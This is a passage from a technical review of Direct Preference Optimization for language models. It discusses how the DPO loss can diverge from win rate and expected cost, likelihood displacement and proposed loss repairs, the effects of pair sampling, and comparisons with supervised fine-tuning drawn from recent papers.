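| Second candidate | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.199 | 0.860 | 0.78 | 0.52 |

Zhang and Ranganath report losses of 0.51 and 0.78 for the two candidates, and win rates of 0.54 and 0.67. These figures don't follow from the probabilities they state, which give the values in the table, but the conclusion is the same. The second candidate is far better but has the higher loss, so anyone choosing by loss would keep the first, which has barely improved.

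Two errors account for about three quarters of the second candidate's loss. Its implicit rewards put the strong output ahead of the mediocre one by 8.3, when the correct margin is 2.2, and wrongly rank the poor output above the mediocre one. Neither error affects the cost much, because this generator almost never writes the mediocre output. The DPO loss measures how well the implicit rewards predict the labels, and a generator whose rewards predict them badly can still write good outputs. The predictions are exactly right only at the optimum.

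Adding the KL penalty to the expected cost gives 2.12 for the first candidate and 2.04 for the second. The second is still better, so the penalty doesn't explain the discrepancy. In another example, one generator has a lower loss than another (0.59 against 0.64) but a slightly lower win rate, a higher expected cost and a larger divergence from the reference model.

These proofs show that such generators exist, but real training may rarely reach them. Zhang and Ranganath found many mismatched pairs among 5,000 generators, but they drew the generators at random, not from training runs. The first training step is also safe under the conditions given earlier, since it goes roughly in the direction reinforcement learning would take. Still, Zhang and Ranganath cite several earlier experiments in which language models' loss and win rate did not improve together. They also suggest that the mismatch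 explains why it can help to stop DPO after one pass through the data, long before any sign of overfitting.

The loss can also be low when the chosen output is still very unlikely, as with the expert solutions to mathematics problems. Yang and colleagues add that if the reference model starts out badly wrong, the generator may still give the rejected output a higher probability than the chosen one. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen output a probability of 0.001 and the rejected one 0.1, and training moves them to 0.01 and 0.05. At a beta of 1, the loss on this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.05, and the weight on the pair falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The generator is still five times as likely to write the rejected output, but the pair now has too little weight to change that much further.

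### How win rate relates to expected cost

Zhang and Ranganath write about win rates because they start from preference data, where costs may not exist. The two quantities are closely linked. If $y$ comes from the generator and $y_0$ from the opponent, the win rate is the average of $P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)$. Averaging the log-odds of winning instead gives, under the Bradley-Terry model,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\big[C(x, y_0)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[C(x, y)\big]$$

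The right-hand side is how far the generator's expected cost is below the opponent's. Zhang and Ranganath's results cover any increasing function of the winning probability, including the log-odds, so DPO's failure also applies to the expected cost.

The ordinary win rate and the expected cost can still rank two generators differently, because the probability of winning a comparison cannot exceed 1, however large the gap in cost. A generator whose cost is 2 lower than its opponent's on 80% of inputs and 10 higher on the other 20% wins about 70% of comparisons, but its expected cost is 0.4 higher. Zhang and Ranganath prove that some form of win rate is the only sound way to evaluate a generator from preference data alone. A designer with a cost function has more than preference data, and should measure the cost itself if the size of the cost is meaningful.

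### When both probabilities fall

The loss on a pair depends on the two outputs' probabilities only through their ratio, so it can fall while both outputs become less likely. Suppose the chosen and rejected outputs both start at a probability of 0.10, and training lowers the chosen one to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.001. The chosen output is now 50 times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.02 at a beta of 1, or to 0.52 at a beta of 0.1. But the two outputs have lost a total probability of 0.149, which has moved to outputs that nobody scored. If the chosen output has a cost of 1 and the rejected one a cost of 2, the expected cost falls only if the average cost of those other outputs is less than about 1.66.

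This happens in real training, and Razin and colleagues call it likelihood displacement in their 2024 paper on unintentional unalignment. In *C2-DPO*, a later version of their work on DPO as classification, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) trained Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback and saw the combined log-probability of the two outputs drop sharply.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call the underlying weakness "likelihood underdetermination". Adding the same constant to the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected outputs leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not determine their absolute values. Once the ratio of the chosen output's probability to the rejected output's is large enough, the weight on the pair approaches zero, and training does almost nothing to raise the chosen output's probability again.

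Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) add in *Rethinking DPO* that, because of the logarithm, a small drop in the rejected output's probability can lower the loss a lot. At the end of the example, halving the rejected output's probability, a change of 0.0005, lowers the loss exactly as much as doubling the chosen output's, a change of 0.05. With a hard label, lowering the rejected output's probability can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, whatever happens to the chosen output's probability.

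That shows why the loss permits the chosen output's probability to fall, but not why gradient descent makes it fall. If a model had a separate adjustable score for every output, a DPO step on one pair would raise the chosen output's score, lower the rejected one's by the same amount and leave the rest unchanged, so the chosen output's probability would always rise. In a neural network, all outputs share the same parameters, so making one text less likely can also make a similar text less likely. This fits an earlier proposal, listed by Guo and colleagues, that the fall comes from similarity between the model's internal representations of the two outputs. It suggests that hard negatives, such as feature descriptions that differ by a few words, may be particularly likely to cause the fall.

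### A penalty that covers only the data

Asadi and colleagues approach the same behaviour from the derivation. They replace the KL penalty with a sum over only those outputs that appear in the data:

$$\beta \sum_{y \in \text{data}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The usual derivation from this objective gives the same DPO loss. The ordinary KL divergence is never negative, because when some outputs lose probability, others must gain it. The restricted sum covers only outputs in the data, so it can leave out those gains and fall below zero. Each term is lowest when the output's probability is $1/e$, or 37%, of its reference value, so a generator can lower this penalty by making every output in the data less likely.

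Asadi and colleagues prove that at the optimum of the restricted problem, an output in the data has at most 37% of its reference probability if some output outside the data has at least as high a reward. This condition will usually hold, even for the chosen output, because only two outputs are scored and an enormous number are not. The proof establishes that the loss alone can't be used to tell whether an objective controls the unscored outputs or ignores them. It doesn't establish that DPO solves the restricted problem, since the full penalty leads to the same loss.

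In practice, the unscored outputs are somewhat controlled. Asadi and colleagues sampled 32 outputs per prompt from trained models and found that the models trained with a larger beta had diverged less from the reference model. They suggest that DPO gives the model little incentive to move probability to texts very different from those in the data.

A fall in the chosen output's probability is also not always a fault. In the earlier example with costs of 2, 1 and 0, B beats A, yet B's probability drops from 0.30 to 0.29 at the true optimum because C is better than both. Asadi and colleagues found in their experiments that raising the chosen output's probability did not always give the best final model, and that the best results usually came when some unseen answers became more likely. The expected cost depends on which outputs gain the probability, and we can only find that out by drawing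 new samples.

### Changing the loss to hold the chosen output up

The simplest fix adds a supervised term, $-\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$, to the DPO loss. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an $\alpha$ above about 0.25 makes the move in the example raise the total loss. But Cho and colleagues show that the right $\alpha$ is hard to find. The combined loss pushes up the chosen output's log-probability with a strength of $\beta$ times the DPO weight, plus $\alpha$. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\alpha$ at 1, both common settings, the supervised part is at least ten times as strong as the DPO part. It also stays constant while the DPO part fades, so training drifts towards plain imitation of the chosen outputs.

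DPO-Positive (DPOP) instead adds a penalty only when the chosen output becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. Cho and colleagues object that a large enough drop in the rejected output's probability can still outweigh the penalty. In the example, the move lowers the loss for any penalty weight below about 5.6, and a larger drop would offset a larger weight.

Their own method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected output's probability in the loss with a mixture:

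$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^- \mid x) = \lambda\, \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)$$

The mixture cannot fall below $(1-\lambda)$ times the reference probability, which limits the gain from suppressing the rejected output. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the rejected output in the example counts as 0.0505 instead of 0.001. The chosen output's 0.05 is then slightly less than the mixture, so the move raises the loss instead of lowering it. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the chosen output's probability can't fall below $(1-\lambda)$ times its reference probability as long as the loss never rises. They report that Bounded-DPO outperformed DPO and the two repairs above. However, for a single pair with a hard label, the Bounded-DPO loss is lowest when the chosen output has all the probability, so it does not restore the limit on drift that hard labels remove.

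Asadi and colleagues add a penalty on the combined change of the two outputs:

$$\lambda \left( \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right)^2$$

The penalty is zero when one output's probability rises by the same factor as the other's falls. Adding the penalty to DPO improved Zephyr-7B's results on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that a judge model scores, and a 13-billion-parameter model also improved. On summaries of Reddit posts, the penalty helped only at higher sampling temperatures, which make the models' writing more random.

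Guo and colleagues change the part of the loss that lets the level drift. They show that, with every output available for comparison, the DPO loss has the same gradient as a sum of two terms:

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[s(y) \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_2}\Big[\text{KL}\big(\mathcal{B}(\tfrac{1}{2}) \,\|\, \mathcal{B}(\sigma(\hat r_\theta(y_1) - \hat r_\theta(y_2)))\big)\Big]$$

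Here $s(y)$ is the average probability that $y$ beats another output, minus one half, and $\mathcal{B}(p)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. The first term raises the probability of outputs that win more than half the time and lowers that of the others. The second term keeps all implicit rewards close together, which holds the generator near the reference model. The second term does not use the labels, so it could cover all outputs, but ordinary DPO restricts it to scored outputs, which causes the underdetermination.

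Guo and colleagues cannot include every unscored output separately, so they treat them all as one "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total for the scored outputs. At the optimum, a chosen output must gain more, relative to its reference probability, than the unscored outputs do. The example breaks this rule because the chosen output's probability halved while that of the unscored outputs rose from 0.80 to 0.949, a factor of 1.19. With a single pair, the chosen output must end above its starting probability, since otherwise every output would have lost probability.

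Guo and colleagues report results comparable to DPO's or better. With their method, a designer could also use the costs directly and keep their magnitudes, because the score $s(y)$ can be a number given to each output, measured relative to the average. Like the other repairs, the method doesn't identify which unscored outputs are good.

### Where the pairs come from

If soft labels come from exact costs, the pairs cover all the outputs and the model is flexible enough, the source of the pairs doesn't affect the optimum. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, show how fragile this is. Most of their analysis concerns IPO, the method with a fixed target margin, because its optimum has a simple formula. In the notation used here, if both outputs of each pair are independent draws from a distribution $\mu$, the optimum is

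$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]\right)$$

DPO favours each output according to how often it is preferred to the outputs it is compared with in the data. Changing those other outputs can therefore change which output DPO favours most.

Of the two feature descriptions in the discussion of rankings, the reliable one always gives an activation of 50, and the erratic one gives 60 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 36. A third, weak description always gives 10. If nearly all the opponents are weak, the reliable description wins almost every time and the erratic one wins 60% of the time. At a beta of 0.1, IPO then multiplies the odds of the reliable description against the erratic one by about 55. If nearly all the opponents are the reliable description, it ties with itself while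 the erratic one still wins 60% of the time. IPO then multiplies the odds by 2.7 in favour of the erratic one. A generator that has learned to avoid weak descriptions could therefore start to prefer the worse of the other two, only because its samples have improved. Averaging the activations before making the labels avoids this.

Chen and colleagues prove that when one output beats each of the others more than half the time, some sampling distribution makes IPO rank it first, but no single distribution does so in every such case. If preferences grow stronger as outputs get further apart in the ranking, as they do under the Bradley-Terry model, IPO preserves the order under any sampling distribution, but the size of the gaps still depends on the distribution. In the example with A, B and C at a beta of 0.1, IPO multiplies C's odds against B by 4.5 if nearly all opponents are A, and by 10 if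 nearly all are C. Sampling from a better generator therefore tends to make the next generator's distribution more concentrated.

The effect can build up when each round supplies the samples and the reference model for the next. Chen and colleagues prove that with large updates and mostly fresh samples, the generator can collapse onto a few outputs, or oscillate if the preferences form a cycle. They find similar behaviour for DPO. Both human judges and hard labels from noisy costs can produce such cycles. Suppose the first of three descriptions gives activations of 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. All three average 5, yet the first beats the second in five of the nine possible pairings, the second beats the third equally often, and so does the third against the first.

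### When the model cannot fit the costs

When a model has limited flexibility, the DPO optimum depends on which pairs are sampled, even if every label is correct. Gopalan and colleagues describe DPO in this case as a misspecified estimator, meaning one that fits data with a family of functions that doesn't contain the true function. In their example with outputs P, Q and R, DPO lowered the probability of Q, the best output, because nearly all the pairs compared P with R. If nearly all the pairs compared P with Q instead, DPO would raise the probability of Q, even with the same costs and model.

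Gopalan and colleagues' fix, AuxDPO, adds a free correction to each output's implicit reward during training. Unrestricted corrections could explain all the labels, and the generator would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only corrections that would not change the direction in which reinforcement learning moves the generator when the generator stays close to the reference model. In the example, P and Q must have the same correction, but R's can differ. The gap between P's and Q's implicit rewards must then come from the generator, while the corrections account for the remaining differences. All three labels fit exactly at $\theta = -0.5$, however uneven the counts, as long as each pair occurs. Q's probability rises from 0.33 to 0.51 and the expected cost falls from 1 to 0.80, whereas DPO raised the expected cost to about 1.15.

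They tested the method on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, after training Llama-3.1-8B either on other questions from the same set or on UltraFeedback's chat answers:

| Method | Trained on MMLU-Pro | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 46.6% | 27.1% |
| IPO | 47.2% | 31.7% |
| DPOP | 48.3% | 32.6% |
| AuxDPO | 52.0% | 39.3% |

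DPO on chat answers lowered the model's accuracy in some subjects, from 38.1% to 32.6% in history and from 27.3% to 23.6% in law. AuxDPO improved both. These results are better evidence that AuxDPO works than that misspecification caused the drops, since IPO and DPOP also beat DPO here without addressing misspecification. Some misspecification is still likely, because a large network may be flexible enough for one input but has to use the same parameters for all of them.

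### Choosing a checkpoint by its cost

Since the loss is an unreliable guide, Zhang and Ranganath recommend using another measure to choose among checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training. For a designer with a cost function, the natural measure is the average cost of fresh outputs. At each checkpoint, the generator writes outputs for a fixed set of inputs that are not in the training data, and the designer compares the average costs.

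With SAEExplainer's scoring method, scoring one new description for each of 300 unseen features would take 1,200 texts per checkpoint, 1% of the number needed to make one round of pairs. If scores run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 300 features has a standard error of about 0.017. Using the same features for every checkpoint usually makes the comparison more precise, because differences in difficulty between features cancel.

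An average can hide inputs on which the generator has become worse. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, prove that DPO and a wide class of related losses cannot improve a generator on inputs where it is weak without also changing it on inputs where it is already ideal. This is because the loss starts at the same value on every input, and moving away from the reference model can nearly always reduce it. Their ideal is a particular distribution of outputs, and minimising the penalised expected cost also moves a generator away from such a distribution whenever the costs differ. The result is therefore less worrying for someone who wants only a low cost than for someone who also wants variety. It is still a good reason to measure the change in cost on each input, and the KL divergence on the same samples.

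It also helps to record the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected outputs, because a steep fall in both suggests that probability is moving to unscored outputs. The new samples then show whether those outputs are better or worse. The checkpoint with the lowest measured cost probably owes some of its result to luck, so a fair estimate of its cost requires inputs that were not used to choose it.

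## When is DPO better than supervised fine-tuning?

Supervised fine-tuning needs target outputs, which can come from an expert, a stronger model or the generator itself. Expert outputs are ground truth, so they are missing in the tasks where a cost function is most useful, and a stronger model may not exist. The generator's own outputs are always available. The designer can sample several for each input, score them, and train the generator to copy the one with the lowest cost. This is the fairest baseline for DPO when there is a cost function, because it uses the same samples and scores. Unlike DPO, it does not use the rejected outputs for training.

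### Copying the cheapest sample

Zhang and Ranganath give an exact formula for how much copying can achieve. Suppose the starting generator $\pi_0$ writes two outputs for an input, and supervised training copies the preferred one. Let $w(y)$ be the probability that $y$ beats a random output of $\pi_0$. Since $y$ can be either the first or the second sample, the distribution of preferred outputs is

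$$\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x) = 2\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,w(y)$$

The average of $w$ over the outputs of $\pi_0$ is one half, because the generator wins half its comparisons with itself. If training reproduces $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ exactly, the win rate against the starting generator is

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, w(y) = 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[w(y)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\,\text{Var}_{\pi_0}\big[w(y)\big]$$

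The gain therefore depends on how much the generator's outputs vary in quality, and a generator whose outputs are all equally good gains nothing.

With an exact cost and no ties, $w(y)$ is the share of outputs with a higher cost than $y$. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12 and the win rate is two thirds. Among $n+1$ independent outputs, each is equally likely to have the lowest cost, so a new output beats the best of $n$ others with probability $1/(n+1)$. Copying the lowest-cost output of $n$ samples therefore gives a win rate of $n/(n+1)$, which is 80% for four samples and 94% for sixteen.

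In the example with outputs A, B and C, copying the lower-cost of two samples would reduce the expected cost from 1.3 to 0.89, and copying the lowest-cost of four would reduce it to 0.47. DPO with exact soft labels reaches 0.65 at a beta of 1 and 0.24 at a beta of 0.5. In theory, DPO can reduce the expected cost further by lowering beta, while copying needs more samples or more rounds. Adding rounds takes fewer samples, because if each round reproduced its targets exactly, two rounds with four samples each would give the same distribution as copying the best of sixteen.

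Copying the best samples also achieves its win rate with close to the smallest possible divergence from the reference model. Without ties, the KL divergence for the best of $n$ is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. For four samples this is 0.64, with a win rate of 80%, and no distribution with that win rate can have a divergence below 0.62. Zhang and Ranganath cite an earlier finding that the best of $n$ samples comes close to the trade-off that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is meant to reach. Since the target distribution for copying is already nearly ideal, any advantage of DPO must come mainly from how training proceeds or where the outputs come from.

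### What a rejected output adds

When both outputs of a pair come from the current generator, the rejected one adds surprisingly little at first. The two outputs together are just two ordinary samples, and the gradient of a sample's log-probability averages to zero. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

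Raising the probability of the chosen output and lowering that of the rejected one therefore move the model's parameters in the same direction on average. With hard labels, the average DPO gradient at the first step is exactly $\beta$ times the supervised fine-tuning gradient.

The rejected output reduces noise in the update. If two descriptions of a feature both begin with "references to naval ships", supervised fine-tuning makes those words more likely whether or not they affect the score. In DPO, the contributions of these shared words cancel, so the update concentrates on the words that differ.

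The two methods diverge as training continues. Supervised fine-tuning is finished when the generator produces the chosen outputs as often as they occur in the data, whereas DPO keeps increasing the margin between chosen and rejected outputs, without limit if the labels are hard. The methods also differ from the start if the outputs come from another model. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the generator all of that model's traits, good and bad, while in DPO the traits shared by the chosen and rejected outputs cancel out.

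### Learning from outputs worse than one's own

The clearest demonstration of this last difference is delta learning, Geng and colleagues' term for improving a generator with pairs in which neither output is better than the generator's own. Besides the experiments described earlier, they twice directly compared training a model to copy outputs with training it to prefer one output over another.

In the first, they took UltraFeedback and removed every answer from a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena. The remaining chosen answers were better than the rejected ones but came from weaker models than the two they trained. In the second, the chosen answers were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own, and the rejected ones came from the 3-billion-parameter model. Scores are averages over eight benchmarks:

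| Model trained | Chosen answers | Before training | Supervised, chosen only | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | From weaker models | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | From weaker models | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Its own | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning on weak answers hurts because a model that learns to copy them gives answers that are just as weak. The gains from DPO are small, between 0.4 and 1.2 points, but reversing the labels in the second experiment lowered the score to 63.2, so it mattered which answer was labelled as better.

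The gains were larger for Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had not yet had any preference training. Using DPO to train it to prefer a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to those of a 0.5-billion-parameter one raised its benchmark average from 57.2 to 59.3, although the better Qwen model scored only 45.8. Supervised fine-tuning on Qwen answers helped only when the Qwen model was stronger than Tülu. DPO with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved Tülu more than fine-tuning on answers from the 72-billion-parameter one. Geng and colleagues add that Tülu had already been fine-tuned on answers from strong models, which may have left less to gain from more of the same training.

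They also prove that delta learning can work in logistic regression, a simple model that sorts points into two classes. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the correct one. A student learns to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a weaker teacher. On average, each update moves the student along the difference between the teachers' directions:

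$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

The stronger teacher $\theta_c$ is closer to the correct direction than the weaker teacher $\theta_r$, so the difference between them always has a component in that direction, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The difference also contains the teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, these are nearly at right angles to the student's own errors and seldom reinforce them, but they build up if training continues too long. When the space has more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% can improve a student with 80% accuracy.

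The theorem guarantees an improvement, but it may be small. If the errors of the two teachers and the student are all unrelated, the student in this example can reach at most 80.2%. If both teachers err in the same direction, most of their error cancels, and the student can reach 87.4%. This suggests that delta learning should work best when the two sources differ in quality and little else, as two models from the same family may.

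### Adoption and limits

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later family of open models, reports that further supervised training on reasoning written by the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made Olmo worse. The developers then paired the same kind of reasoning with much worse reasoning and trained on the pairs with DPO, which raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo's scores on 14 of 17 benchmarks. Its accuracy rose from 66.2% to 70.7% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and from 75.8% to 81.9% on the programming test LiveCodeBench. Its scores on two tests of instruction following fell by about three points each.

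*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network, on Olmo's preference data. At first, the model was less accurate after DPO than it had been after supervised training. The developers then switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly over the parts of the network, and DPO improved the quality of the model's answers without harming its reasoning. *Decomposing the Delta* also supports the method for reasoning. Using DPO to train a model to prefer a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to a 3-billion-parameter model's gave about the same result as training it to prefer correct to incorrect solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1.

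The evidence is not all favourable. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that two models also differ in ways unrelated to quality. If a feature such as bullet points appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's answers and a share $p_r$ of the rejected model's, then the feature alone predicts the label with accuracy

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

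If the preferred outputs come from a model that uses bullet points 80% of the time and the rejected outputs from one that uses them 30% of the time, picking the output with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, identifies the preferred output 75% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't reduce this accuracy, so DPO can lower its loss by learning to favour bullet points instead of quality.

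Curci and colleagues tested this on OLMo2-1B-SFT. Training on the original preference data, in which a judge model ranked answers from many models, raised its average score by 4.8 points. When they rewrote the answers with a single pair of models and labelled the larger model's answer as chosen, the score fell by 0.14 points on average across several such pairs. Using more than two models, still without a judge, recovered part of the gain for most of the models they trained. The single-pair result conflicts with Geng and colleagues' finding for OLMo-2-7B, where data from a single pair of Qwen models worked as well as the original data. The two studies used different model sizes and mostly different pairs, and neither explains the disagreement.

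*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports another failure, in which the difference between search models with 7 and 3 billion parameters did not improve a stronger student. It also shows that the evidence for labels based on model size can be weak. Checking final answers against the correct ones distinguished the two outputs in only about a fifth of the pairs. In most of the other pairs, both answers were wrong.

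Ranking outputs with a cost function avoids much of this trouble, because both outputs in a pair come from the same generator, so a feature unrelated to the cost is equally common among chosen and rejected outputs. A graded cost can also rank two wrong outputs if one is measurably less wrong.

### Three controlled comparisons

Three papers from 2026 compare DPO with supervised training while holding much else fixed. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) concerns an unusual ability. The researchers add a vector to a model's activations that represents a concept, such as bread, and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. The score is the percentage of trials in which it reports one when there is an injection, minus the percentage when there is none. A score of zero means that the reports are uninformative. Starting from the supervised version of OLMo-3.1-32B, the researchers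 trained small adapters on 5,000 preference pairs in different ways:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None (supervised version) | −11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without a reference model | +12.8 |
| Another loss on the margin, with a KL penalty | +14.3 |
| DPO with shuffled labels | +0.6 |
| DPO with reversed labels | −21.8 |
| Supervised, chosen outputs | −13.5 |
| Supervised, chosen outputs, with a KL penalty | −15.6 |
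| Supervised, rejected outputs | −16.2 |

The ability appeared only when training compared the outputs and the labels were right. The reference model wasn't necessary, and adding a KL penalty to supervised training didn't help, so the comparison seems to be responsible. However, nobody had scored the pairs for introspection, and training on any one subject area produced the ability to some extent, so it was a by-product of preference training. Even after DPO, the model detected and correctly named the concept in only 7% of trials. The experiment is good evidence that training on comparisons can teach a model something that training it to copy outputs does not. It is weaker evidence that DPO would lower a chosen cost further than supervised fine-tuning, and it didn't test fine-tuning on the model's own best outputs.

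In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked on a task closer to describing features. They gave hundreds of copies of a language model known behaviours, such as introducing errors when asked to fix spelling, and trained one adapter that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. Because they chose the behaviours, they had true descriptions and used them for supervised training in the first stage.

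For the second stage, they sampled reports from copies held out of the first, and a judge model scored each report's accuracy from 1 to 10. A chosen report had to score at least 7, and a rejected one at least 2 points less. They also added pairs that set the true description against descriptions of other behaviours. This DPO stage made correct reports more frequent, both for behaviours like those in training and on AuditBench, a test with 56 models that hide their behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that DPO suppresses plausible but false reports, which supervised training never marks as wrong. False reports were still common. The study compared stopping after supervised training with continuing with DPO, so some of the gain may come from the extra training and the extra models. Another round of supervised training on the high-scoring reports would have been a useful control.

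The third comparison has better controls in this respect. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, trained a model to reconstruct the reasoning behind a given answer. One version learned by supervised fine-tuning to copy genuine reasoning, and the other learned by DPO to prefer the same reasoning to artificial alternatives. Both used the same number of examples and the same training settings. To measure quality, they trained a small model on each version's reconstructions. The model trained on the DPO version's reconstructions scored higher on all five benchmarks, by 2.4 to 16.7 percentage points. The same settings may not suit both methods equally well, and the supervised version never saw the alternatives. However, DPO's ability to use outputs that supervised training has to discard is one of its advantages.

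These last two studies also show that DPO can be useful even when correct outputs exist. Supervised training shows the generator what a good output looks like, and DPO then corrects its remaining mistakes. SAEExplainer's warm-up serves the same purpose as the supervised training but uses imperfect descriptions instead of true ones.

### Where supervised training does as well

DPO's theoretical advantage is partly lost in practice. Zhang and Ranganath trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on preferences from a judge model and compared the results with the win rates that theory predicts. Supervised training on preferred outputs came close to its predicted win rate. DPO came close at larger values of beta but fell short at smaller ones, where it should have the greatest advantage over supervised training. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that DPO has the better objective but supervised training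 is easier to optimise. Neither method has win rate-correspondence, so a lower loss does not guarantee better outputs with either.

The two methods nearly coincide in the case mentioned earlier, where the chosen outputs stay fixed and every rejected output is a new sample from the current generator. Near the start of training, every pair has a weight of about one half, and the gradient from the rejected samples averages to zero. Pan and colleagues prove that what remains is approximately the gradient of

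$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\right)$$

This kind of DPO is equivalent to supervised training with a weak KL penalty. In an experiment on UltraFeedback, it had a length-controlled win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for supervised training on the same chosen answers. The equivalence doesn't cover rejected outputs that the designer selects for their high cost, because the gradient from those outputs does not average to zero.

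Supervised training on these answers also scored close to ordinary DPO with the worst answer rejected, which reached 36.5%. The best answers here were generally better than the model's own, and copying should work well in that case. DPO still did better on other tests. It raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 62.1% to 64.8%, while supervised training lowered it to 61.6%.

Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, argue that ranking is not enough for tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. They collected wrong solutions to mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B and had Gemini 2.5 Pro correct them with as few changes as possible. This gave about 4,000 pairs in which most of the text is the same. They compared several ways of training on these pairs, and two ways of copying whole solutions. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests, accuracy on the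 game Connect 4, which was not in the training data, and accuracy in following instructions:

| Training | Mathematics | Connect 4 | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 10.9 | 83.0 |
| Supervised, Gemini's own solutions | 41.0 | 12.0 | 79.6 |
| Supervised, the model's own correct solutions | 47.3 | 3.1 | 81.5 |
| Supervised, corrected solutions | 50.5 | 14.1 | 80.0 |
| DPO, corrected over wrong | 46.9 | 31.8 | 84.7 |
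| Scoring each solution separately | 52.1 | 36.0 | 84.8 |

Copying the stronger model harmed performance even in mathematics, and copying the model's own correct solutions helped little. Copying the corrected solutions improved mathematical performance much more than DPO did, but all three kinds of copying made the model worse at following instructions.

To find out why DPO avoided this damage, Lin and Han trained on the corrected solutions alone, with the loss $-\log \sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y^+))$. This also preserved instruction following, at 83.7%, so the protection comes from measuring progress against the reference model, not from the rejected solutions. As a solution's implicit reward grows, the gradient shrinks and training on that solution practically stops, whereas the ordinary supervised loss keeps raising its probability. But accuracy in mathematics fell to 45.3%. Without rejected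 solutions in training, wrong solutions became more likely along with the right ones, because they share so much text.

DPO had the opposite problem. It reduced the loss mainly by making the wrong solutions less likely, and late in training the right ones stopped gaining. Lin and Han therefore score each solution on its own. The simplest version of their loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^+)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-\hat r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)$$

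With this loss, training still pushes the chosen output's probability up after the rejected one's has fallen sharply. In the earlier example, where the chosen output fell from 0.10 to 0.05 and the rejected one from 0.10 to 0.001, DPO at a beta of 1 gives the chosen output a weight of 0.02, while this loss gives it 0.67. The version in the table also subtracts a running average from both implicit rewards, which keeps the gradient from shrinking too early.

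Ranking can still work when answers are either right or wrong. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, DPO on a model's own correct and incorrect solutions improved its mathematics. DPO more likely failed on Lin and Han's pairs because the two outputs in each pair are nearly identical, which is when DPO is most prone to lower the probability of both. Lin and Han's loss would also need adapting for a graded cost. It rewards making every chosen output more likely and every rejected one less likely, so the designer has to decide which costs count as good. A description that activates a feature at 33 may be the best available for one feature and a poor one for another, whereas DPO only needs a ranking of two descriptions for the same feature.

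## When is DPO better than matching a teacher's logits?

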